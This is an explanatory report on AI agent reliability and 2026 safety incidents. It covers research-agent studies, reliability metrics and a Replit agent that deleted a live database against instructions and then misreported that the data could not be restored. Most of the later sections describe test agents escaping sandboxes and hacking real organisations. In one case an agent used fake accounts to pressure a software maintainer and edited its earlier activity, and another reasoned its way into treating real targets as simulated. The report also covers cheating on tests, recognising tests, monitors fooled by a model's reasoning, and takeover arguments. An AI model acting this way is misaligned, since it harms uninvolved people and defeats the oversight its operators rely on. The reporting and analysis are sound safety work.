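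The proof, the exam and the software project all have answers that people or software can check. Lean rejects an invalid step, and a programmer can test whether the new version of a program behaves like the old one. An AI system can therefore fail many times before it succeeds. If it passes a task 80% of the time, then in five independent attempts it has a 99.97% chance of passing at least once but only a 33% chance of passing every time. The chance of at least one success matters more to a mathematician, who needs only one correct proof, while an airline that lets an AI agent issue refunds has to consider how likely the agent is to get every one right.

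### Research tasks that agents still fail

In October 2026, OpenAI's agents independently completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the figure for March at 23%. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates by kind of work ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. Between August and October, agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks and 43% of work on research infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

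A critic could cite the 46% completion rate as proof that agents still fail more often than they succeed, but the rate doubled in seven months, so this argument may not hold for long. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026), OpenAI warned that part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers hand over.

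OpenAI also asked its researchers where the main ideas for its models had come from. Those who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every central idea in GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released about two months later, some of them described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, its coding agent. Researchers on later stages still credited people with every idea they named. Some complained that the agents lacked research taste, but one had no confidence that people would keep their lead for long.

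Research questions often have no known answer to check results against. In 2018 Marcus warned that "life is not a Kaggle competition", referring to a website where programmers compete on neatly prepared data. A researcher has to decide which question to pursue, what would count as evidence, and when to give up. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could do this kind of work. They gave the central question of each of two unpublished conference papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had $3,000 to spend on the model, additional money for computing, and six days to write its own paper. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results.

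Both agents reviewed the literature, repaired crashing computers and ran hundreds of experiments with only minor help from people. But the graders rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent tried a few methods that failed and concluded that no method of that kind could work. The other had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on an approach after five.

Kirgis and colleagues had also given the agents AI reviewers, which found many of the flaws that the human experts later pointed out. In fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again, as they needed to. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit. But the agents did not hide bad results, and they dropped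 their ambitious early claims when the experiments failed.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that their well-known position on self-improvement could have influenced how they did the research. But the research team included people who disagreed with them, and an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways on one of the two questions. Twelve of the researchers had made forecasts. The median forecast was a 30% chance that the agents would produce a paper good enough for at least a weak acceptance, so the rejections were not very surprising. Most of the twelve had wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on engineering problems.

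A common test of AI research systems is to submit their papers to a conference, but readers may learn little from an acceptance about how often a system succeeds. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to have AI agents produce a research paper from start to finish. Three failed, and the fourth produced a paper that was accepted by a venue requiring AI systems as first authors. Trehan and Chopra reported their failures, but a company could submit dozens of papers and mention only the successes. Reviewers are also inconsistent. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them.

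Proponents of rapid self-improvement can answer that AI may not need to do open-ended research. Much of the work of building a better model is raising scores that a computer can measure, which agents already do well. Kirgis and colleagues admit that they do not know how much progress at the leading companies depends on open-ended questions. Kapoor and Narayanan expect faster progress on measurable goals, such as making models cheaper to run, but do not think it will cause an intelligence explosion. The study supports their view of what agents could do in mid-2026, but it does not cover the more capable models released since then.

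### A deleted database

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from Replit. He had told it to make no further changes without permission, but it deleted the live database, including records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then told him that the data could not be restored, but he recovered it. Replit's chief executive apologized, and the company began to separate customers' development databases from their live ones.

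Lemkin could not have foreseen this from an average success rate, which counts a deleted database and a misspelled file name as one failure each. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use the case to argue that researchers should measure reliability separately from accuracy, as engineers do for aircraft and nuclear reactors. Several of them also worked on the study of open-ended research. The paper divides reliability into four dimensions and measures them with twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1.

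| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated attempts at a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Actions chosen | Whether the agent takes the same kinds of action each time |
| | Order of actions | Whether it takes them in the same order |
| | Resources | Whether it uses similar amounts of time and money |
| Robustness | Faults | How much accuracy survives when tools break or time out |
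| | Environment | How much survives when data formats or field names change |
| | Prompt | How much survives when the user words the request differently |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate |
| | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher on tasks the agent gets right |
| | Brier score | Both of these together |
| Safety | Compliance | How often the agent obeys rules such as checking a customer's identity |
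| | Harm | How mild the consequences are when it breaks one |

Each robustness metric is the agent's accuracy under the changed conditions divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. The Brier score is 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. An agent that is 90% confident therefore loses 0.81 on a task it fails and 0.01 on a task it completes successfully.

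An agent can be well calibrated but poor at discrimination, meaning that its confidence doesn't separate the tasks it gets right from those it gets wrong. For example, an agent that reports 70% confidence on every task and succeeds on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help users decide which results to check.

The overall score averages consistency, robustness and the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster, such as an agent deleting the database 1% of the time and behaving safely the other 99%.

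### The formula for outcome consistency

Outcome consistency is the average over all tasks of

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. Two agents that both have 80% accuracy can get very different scores. If one always passes the same 80% of tasks and always fails the rest, p is either 1 or 0. Both values give a score of 1, so its average is 1. If the other passes every task on four attempts out of five, p is always 0.8, and its score is (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36. A company can learn which tasks the first agent fails and give them to a person. It has no such remedy for the second, because any task might go wrong.

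An agent that fails every task every time also scores 1 on this measure, so a weak agent can look very consistent. Scores are also inflated when each task is attempted only a few times, and Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times. An agent with an 80% chance of success on every task has a true score of 0.36, but it will sometimes succeed five times in a row by luck, so its expected score over five attempts is about 0.49. An agent that succeeds at random half the time has a true score of zero but an expected score of about 0.2.

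### What the measurements found

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service at an airline, where the agent can change bookings and issue refunds. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the main results use the other 26.

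The researchers reworded each request in five ways and made tools fail at random 20% of the time. After each task they asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100. Another model, GPT-4o, checked records of the agents' actions for broken rules. The scores below come from Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which appears to average the two sets of tasks.

Outcome consistency ranged from 0.55 to 0.87. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each attempt but in different orders, and the cost of a task could vary greatly. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can approach a problem in more ways. The researchers turned off deliberate randomness where they could, so agents may vary more in ordinary use.

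Most agents coped well with broken tools and changed data formats. Reworded requests caused more trouble, with robustness scores from 0.76 to 0.96. Apple's researchers saw a more severe form of this problem in 2024, when an irrelevant change altered the answer. Rewording did more damage on GAIA than on τ-bench, where an agent has fewer ways to go wrong.

**Predictability.** Calibration improved clearly in recent models. Discrimination, measured by AUC, ranged from 0.54 to 0.75, where guessing would give 0.5. It generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than earlier ones. An agent's confidence scores may therefore roughly match its overall failure rate but still be a poor guide to which tasks it will fail.

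On safety, the newest models broke far fewer rules, and most of the violations were minor. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. Overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. But how small the gains look depends partly on the scale. The agent with the lowest reliability on Princeton's tracker still scores 0.69, although it completes only 17% of its tasks. The agent with the highest scores 0.87 and completes 75%. Between these two agents, the gap to perfect reliability shrinks by 58% and the gap to perfect accuracy by 70%, so by this comparison reliability lags behind accuracy, but not by much.

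Consistency lags more clearly. The weaker of those two agents scores 0.80 for outcome consistency, mostly because it fails so consistently, and the stronger scores only 0.83. Much of the improvement in the overall score comes from better-calibrated confidence.

### How errors add up, and how agents correct them

Small error rates matter more in long tasks. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the result, the chance of completing 100 steps is

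0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

or about 37%. For the 255 moves of an eight-disk Tower of Hanoi, it is about 8%. LeCun used this kind of arithmetic in 2023, counting each word as a step, to argue that language models would drift into error as their answers grew longer, and that the whole approach was doomed.

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that errors are independent and never corrected. If the agent checks each step, catches 90% of its mistakes and redoes those steps, only about one step in 1,000 contains an unnoticed error, and the chance of completing 100 steps correctly rises from 37% to about 90%. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has 17 million lines. If each line had an independent one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, the whole proof would have about one chance in 24 million of being right. Claude could produce it because Lean catches invalid steps. LeCun's conclusion has not held,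 at least for work that a computer can check.

Correction works less well when an agent cannot tell that it has made a mistake, or ignores warnings about it. The agents in the Princeton research study repaired crashed computers, which give an obvious error message, but kept a poor research plan after their reviewers repeatedly criticized it. Correction also comes too late when a step cannot be undone. Lemkin got his data back, but a customer whose database had no backup would have lost theirs.

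The same reasoning applies to AI takeover scenarios. A secret plan with many steps would be fragile if one mistake could expose it, because the system could not simply try again. This gives critics a reason to doubt that unreliable systems could carry out elaborate plots. The argument is weaker if a system can check its work privately or choose steps that look innocent when they fail, and it would no longer hold if people ignored the warning signs.

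### Objections to the measures

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability research is still needed as models improve, because current agents are far from perfect and researchers keep setting harder tasks. They agree that an agent that never failed would be perfectly consistent and would make the research unnecessary. Consistency is also not always good, since someone who asks for story ideas does not want the same ones every time. The researchers accept this and suggest leaving out any measure that does not suit the job.

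A reviewer on PREreview, a website for comments on early versions of papers, raised several technical problems. The overall score gives its three parts equal weight, although a bank would care much more about some failures than others. Some metrics may overlap, so the score could count the same strength twice. The agents' confidence is measured by asking them how confident they are, and wording the question differently might change the numbers. The safety scores depend on an AI judge that can be wrong.

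The Brier score also rewards accuracy. An agent that is certain of every answer and right 95% of the time scores 0.95, even though it gives no warning of its failures. The overall score therefore depends more on capability than the researchers intended, which makes the separate scores for consistency and discrimination more useful.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds that the ranking of agents can depend on which tasks and which judge the researchers choose. It also proposes measuring whether an agent's actions can be reversed and whether people can control it, both of which mattered in the Replit case. Rabanser and colleagues think their tests could have revealed the danger in Replit's agent before its release. That is plausible, but they did not test that agent, and it is easier to pick the right measure after an accident. Denying the agent access to the live database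 would have been a more reliable safeguard.

Readers of an early version also found that the consistency formula wrongly gave a score of zero to any task with mixed results, and the researchers corrected it. The researchers also discovered that some agents could find GAIA's answers in a file on the test computer or on websites that had copied them, and blocked both routes. The general trend remained after these changes.

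### Newer models and human checking

The corrected results include models released up to mid-2026. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable. Princeton's *Agent* page gives GPT-5.5 a consistency score of 0.61 on one set of tasks and 0.84 on the other, so an agent that is dependable in one job may not be in another. In late November 2026, the tracker still had no scores for GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. These models may be more reliable, but nobody has shown it with these tests.

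Rabanser and colleagues say that the more independently an agent works, the more reliable it should be. An agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may still be useful to a programmer who reviews its code, but a company should not let it run a database alone. This advice is sensible as long as the programmer does review the code, but programmers may miss a machine's errors, as pilots and radiologists did. They would catch more if the agent could flag its own doubtful work, but the newest models tested have barely improved at that on open-ended tasks.

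## Agent break-ins and the renewed extinction debate of 2026

The Replit agent deleted a database its user had connected it to. In the summer of 2026, AI agents under test went further and broke into the systems of organizations that had no part in the tests. Investigators were still working out why when the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The extinction debate of 2023 then resumed, with much better evidence about how agents misbehave but little more about how humanity could die out.

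### What the agents did

The main incidents all happened during cybersecurity tests, in which researchers ask a model to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. To measure the model's full ability, they turn off safeguards that normally block an attack.

In July, OpenAI models got past the controls that kept them off the internet and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. Bailey (2026), in *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company*, explains that the models were looking for the answers to a test they were taking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that an unreleased research model was the main cause and that the models also compromised some of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI had seen warning signs weeks earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning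 signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Anthropic then searched the records of its own tests and described four incidents in a September assessment. Each time, the model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open.

| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside computers installed, then entered a security firm's database | Kept calling the internet a simulation |
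| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like its fictional target's, copied user data and deleted records | Recognized that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Internal research model | Broke into outside accounts | Wrongly concluded that it was on a copy of the internet, then stopped when it noticed its mistake |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it tried and failed to abandon its task | Not yet studied in depth |

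The 15 computers probably belonged to security firms that install new software to inspect it. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million records and found no other case as severe.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident in late July during a test that deliberately connected agents to the internet. It ran the test 122 times on several models, and agents acted against real people or organizations in 10 of those runs, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree*. Mythos 5 was responsible for nine of the 10, in 43 attempts, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and UK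 AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says the attempt caused no real-world harm.

### Careless people or misaligned models

One explanation for the break-ins is that careless people gave unreliable agents too much access. The other is that the models pursued their tasks even though they could tell they were acting against people's interests.

Plenty of evidence points to carelessness. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. UK AISI left the internet connection open and the safeguards off, so the software developer Simon Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising". In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, published by the security firm Sophos, McKerchar called the Hugging Face breach more a failure of containment than a story about an attacker. UK AISI had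 also set up its tasks wrongly, so they had no apparent solution. Cyber Daily reports that it had not told the models to avoid manipulating people, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. The testers had therefore over-trusted the models, even though their job was to look for dangerous abilities.

But carelessness cannot explain why some models behaved much worse than others under the same conditions. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the UK incident from one point in the record, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. Impossible tasks do not fully explain the attacks either, since some of UK AISI's agents chose a harmful route even when they had instructions for the intended one.

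In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. It withdrew that account in September, saying it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about what Claude believed from what Claude said. Its researchers had shown other copies of Mythos 5 the results of each action separately and asked whether they came from a real system. These copies judged 79% of the results to be real, whereas Mythos 5 had clearly labelled only about 1% that way during the incident. It could recognize the evidence but mostly did not while pursuing the task.

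The researchers also restarted Mythos 5 just before it committed to the attack, and added signs that the internet was real. It then wrote that the target might be real more often, with the share of runs rising from about 11% to 88%, but it still took actions outside the test in roughly 45% of runs, about as often as before. It stopped using its original route only when given an explicit statement that the target was a live computer on the public internet. Even then, in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

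UK AISI ran a similar experiment about the maintainer it had nearly harmed. When an agent works for a long time, software periodically replaces its history with a summary. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) inserted into this summary up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They either let Mythos 5 continue, with simulated tools, or asked it about the attack. When asked, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was not part of the task once the summary contained about four of these pieces. When allowed to continue, it attacked in every run, even with all 16. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 runs.

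These results seem to conflict with Anthropic's, since one blunt sentence worked in Anthropic's experiment and 16 additions failed in UK AISI's. The warning's position may explain the difference. Anthropic put its sentence immediately before the model's next action, whereas UK AISI's additions were part of a long summary. In another of Anthropic's experiments, a reminder of the task's limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of runs when it came last, but in only 40% when the model had taken three more turns after reading it. A company that states its rules once, at the start of a long job, may therefore get much less protection than it expects.

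Whether Mythos 5 attacked knowingly is harder to establish. Järviniemi and colleagues questioned it in separate runs from those in which it attacked, so its answers show that it could recognize the harm but don't establish that it considered the harm while attacking. Across the models they tested, 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. The other runs look more like negligence than a decision to hurt someone.

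The pattern of its mistakes is better evidence against simple incompetence. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers about whether the maintainer was real. Mythos 5, for example, inferred from a file of instructions for AI coding assistants that the maintainer must be an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. A confused model should sometimes make mistakes in the other direction, but every invalid argument supported concluding that the maintainer was simulated and the attack could go ahead. Mythos 5 also made more of these mistakes than less capable Anthropic models. The researchers call this motivated reasoning and suspect that it was caused by training that rewards finished tasks, but they didn't have enough information about the training to check.

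Proponents of the extinction argument can point to these incidents as a small-scale example of instrumental convergence. Nobody told Mythos 5 to acquire money, but it searched for cryptocurrency to get a phone number, which it needed to open an account that would help it retrieve the hidden data. The incidents also weaken one of Thorstad's reassurances. He reported that GPT-4o rejected a monstrous plan when asked about it, but Mythos 5 often gave the right answer too and then attacked anyway.

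But Anthropic found no sign in its four incidents that a model had goals beyond its task, worked with other agents or tried to hide what it had done. This behavior is closer to the Sorcerer's Apprentice problem that Dietterich and Horvitz described in 2015 than to a bid for power. The UK incident was worse in two respects, though what the agents did still served the assigned task. After the maintainer refused the code, the agent edited its earlier activity and took on a new identity. Another agent left public messages inviting others to join in, and some agents that found the messages followed the instructions.

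The most reasonable account combines the two explanations. Human mistakes let the agents reach real systems, and biased, reckless pursuit of the task led them to attack. Better containment protects people whatever the model's aims, but many useful agents need internet access. Monitoring is an obvious addition, and Anthropic says its new live monitors reliably catch this behaviour. However, AI supervisors can evidently over-trust AI agents too. Another Anthropic monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the targets were simulated.

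### Whether more capable models behave better

If misbehaviour were just a form of unreliability, it might disappear as models improved. Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models on 100 simulated cybersecurity tasks that offered a chance to attack an uninvolved third party.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
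| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |

OpenAI's models attacked more often as they became more capable. Anthropic's did too, up to Mythos 5, after which the rate fell almost to zero. Capability may partly explain the rises. When GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 held back, the explanation in their written reasoning was usually a practical obstacle, and a stronger model can overcome more obstacles. When the newer Anthropic models held back, they mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or outside the task.

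The newer models also suspected much more often that someone was testing their behaviour. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not say whether its successors had become better behaved or better at recognizing tests. GPT-6 Astra's result is uncertain for a different reason. In 89% of runs it correctly wrote that the results of its actions were fabricated, so it might act differently on a real network.

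In December the safety company Gray Swan published more favorable results for the most capable models. It measured how often agents cheat by exploiting a loophole to score well without doing the task. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8% across 25 scenarios. The rate was 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places, and several models that anyone can download were among the worst.

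These figures show that a very capable model can have a low cheating rate, which counts against the idea that misbehaviour must grow with ability. They do not show that ability causes good behaviour, because companies also differ in how hard they train their models not to cheat. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* notes that the models' ranking also changes with the test. Two of Google's Gemini 4 models did best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they were reading. A cheating rate of 0.8% would still mean 8,000 cases in a million similar tasks.

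### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's estimate

Coxon, who was 27, had spent more than two years at OpenAI and a few months at Anthropic. On 8 September he wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He also wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. Evan Hubinger, a researcher still at Anthropic, agreed. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence.

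The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) combined Hubinger's probability with Coxon's date, which makes the forecast far more alarming. Even over a full decade, 10% is a very high estimate. If the risk is the same every year, it means about 1% a year. Carlsmith's 2022 estimate was more than 10% by 2070, and 10% over that period is a little over 0.2% a year.

Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable". But nothing in the posts answered Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that no track record or tested theory supports such probabilities. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, told the Irish Times that predictions are guesses influenced by what people want. She also said that the people who carry most of the risk do not make the decisions. Coxon's readers could share that complaint whatever probability they preferred.

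Coxon's account was better evidence of what people at the two companies think than of what will happen. Gary Marcus made this distinction two days later in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026), a reply to Cooper's television interview with Coxon. Marcus defended Coxon against personal attacks and found it terrifying that companies would keep building something they believed might kill everyone, but he rejected the forecast.

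### The critics' replies

Marcus accepted that machines would presumably become superintelligent eventually, but he complained that nobody had explained with any sophistication how a hostile superintelligence would get from wanting to kill people to killing all of them. He thought people who predict extinction underestimate humanity and know very little about war. He also argued that a decade of such predictions had made the AI companies richer, a version of the corporate-interest argument from 2023. Still, he warned in October that AI would cost lives and that self-regulation would not be enough, as *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (Moriarty, 2026) reports.

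In Prospect, the science writer Philip Ball asked why a junior researcher's posts caused such a panic when Bostrom had made the same claims in 2014. Ball blamed journalists and politicians for assuming that the people who build a technology know best where it leads. He quoted the linguist Emily Bender, who objected to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle" and wanted many kinds of expert to help counter the companies' power.

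Bender's point is strong because forecasting extinction takes much more than knowledge of neural networks. Engineers at Anthropic may be well placed to predict what their next model will do, but they have no special knowledge of epidemics, armies or how governments behave in a crisis. This does not mean the engineers are wrong. Ball was right that the claim was old, but by September there was new evidence that agents working on long tasks could ignore the limits their makers intended.

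In Live Science's *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god*, a writer who helped set up the University of Surrey's Institute for People-Centred Artificial Intelligence argues that the central problem is trusting AI too soon. The writer is most worried about incomplete intelligences that pursue narrow objectives with access to critical infrastructure, rather than the smartest systems. This describes Mythos 5 quite well. The writer also fears that executives will mistake fluent text for dependable work and dismiss employees before AI can replace them, losing knowledge that the company cannot easily recover.

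The essay predicts that a damaging cyberattack will cause a political backlash, and suggests that advanced AI may prove too expensive and not useful enough to continue on its present path. The second suggestion is the essay's weakest part because it assumes AI still fails at long-term planning and consistent reasoning, in a year when agents supervised by one engineer rewrote a very large program in 11 days. The warning about access does not depend on it, because a more useful agent is likely to get more access, whether or not that access is warranted.

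Talking Points Memo took a position between the two camps. It called extinction an unhelpful way to think about AI, even if the risk is real, because people cannot picture it well enough to plan for it. It suggested thinking instead about a scenario in which an AI system takes over the Pacific Northwest's electricity grid and locks the operators out. Engineers can ask how likely that is and what would prevent it. But preparing for recoverable disasters may not protect people from an unrecoverable one.

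### How extinction would happen

Marcus singled out *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as the best attempt to answer his question. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that companies grow AI systems rather than design them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until a system does well, but nobody can tell from those numbers what it will pursue in new circumstances. They compare this to evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because sugar supplies energy, and people then invented sweeteners that supply none. A superintelligence, they argue, could develop equally unexpected aims and kill people as a side effect of pursuing them.

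The book does illustrate one possible route with a story in which an escaped AI system releases an engineered disease. Marcus found this part unconvincing, but Yudkowsky and Soares do not rest their case on it. They argue that people could be sure of losing to a superintelligence without knowing how, just as a novice playing a strong chess program cannot predict its moves but can confidently predict who will win. They add that any method people could describe in advance would probably be cruder than the one the superintelligence used.

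The chess comparison answers a demand for the exact method, but it assumes that skill decides the outcome. In chess both players start with equal forces. Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo in July because he had a two-stone head start, and people would already control the power stations, factories and weapons at the start of a conflict with AI. How much a head start is worth depends on physical facts about disease, industry and war, so Marcus is right to ask about them. The comparison also doesn't address whether a system would want to fight.

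Researchers at the Rand Corporation examined nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate as possible means of extinction, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026). They found that each would require human action and that anyone trying to cause extinction would face major constraints, though they could not rule it out. One of the researchers, Michael Vermeer, said forecasts of extinction were better understood as prophecies because they all rely on untestable assumptions. The newspaper concluded that people should worry about the humans in charge of AI, who had encouraged the agents' behaviour and stopped watching them.

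These constraints make extinction harder to cause, but an existential catastrophe need not kill everyone. If a superintelligence took permanent control and left some people alive, Marcus's objection about annihilation would not apply. The agent incidents give limited support to the book's claim about training, since good behaviour in conversation did not carry over to long tasks. But people also noticed the problem, published the records and trained later models that attacked far less often, at least in simulations. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that such corrections are possible only while the systems are weaker than the people correcting them.

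### Calls to slow down

The political response had begun before Coxon resigned. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, so that countries could slow down if they decided to, whereas the 2023 letter had demanded an immediate six-month pause.

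In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the call. In its assessment of its break-ins, Anthropic likewise argued that safety research needed time to catch up. That month Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development, but it has not become law. The White House instead obtained voluntary commitments from six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, Reuters reported in December.

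In November, Amodei proposed binding rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Leading laboratories would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators on their premises. The government could block risky training. A laboratory would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

Outside testing and resident evaluators would be useful under either explanation of the summer's break-ins, since an outsider might notice either an open internet connection or a reckless model. The waiting period targets recursive self-improvement more directly. It would give researchers two or three months to study a model before it shaped its successor, though a model that recognizes tests could reveal little in that time.

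Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. TechCentral.ie had voiced a similar suspicion in September, arguing that AI companies were struggling to make money, that customers could easily switch between them, and that the right kind of regulation would keep new competitors out.

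The suspicion is reasonable, but a motive does not show that a rule is bad. Amodei's plan goes further than the warnings of 2023 because it would let a government stop Anthropic's own training runs. Supporting a bill granting that power would be stronger evidence of sincerity than an essay. Who benefits would also depend on the bill's details. Rules that apply only to the largest training runs would fall mainly on Anthropic and its established rivals, whereas expensive licences for every developer would protect those companies from newcomers.
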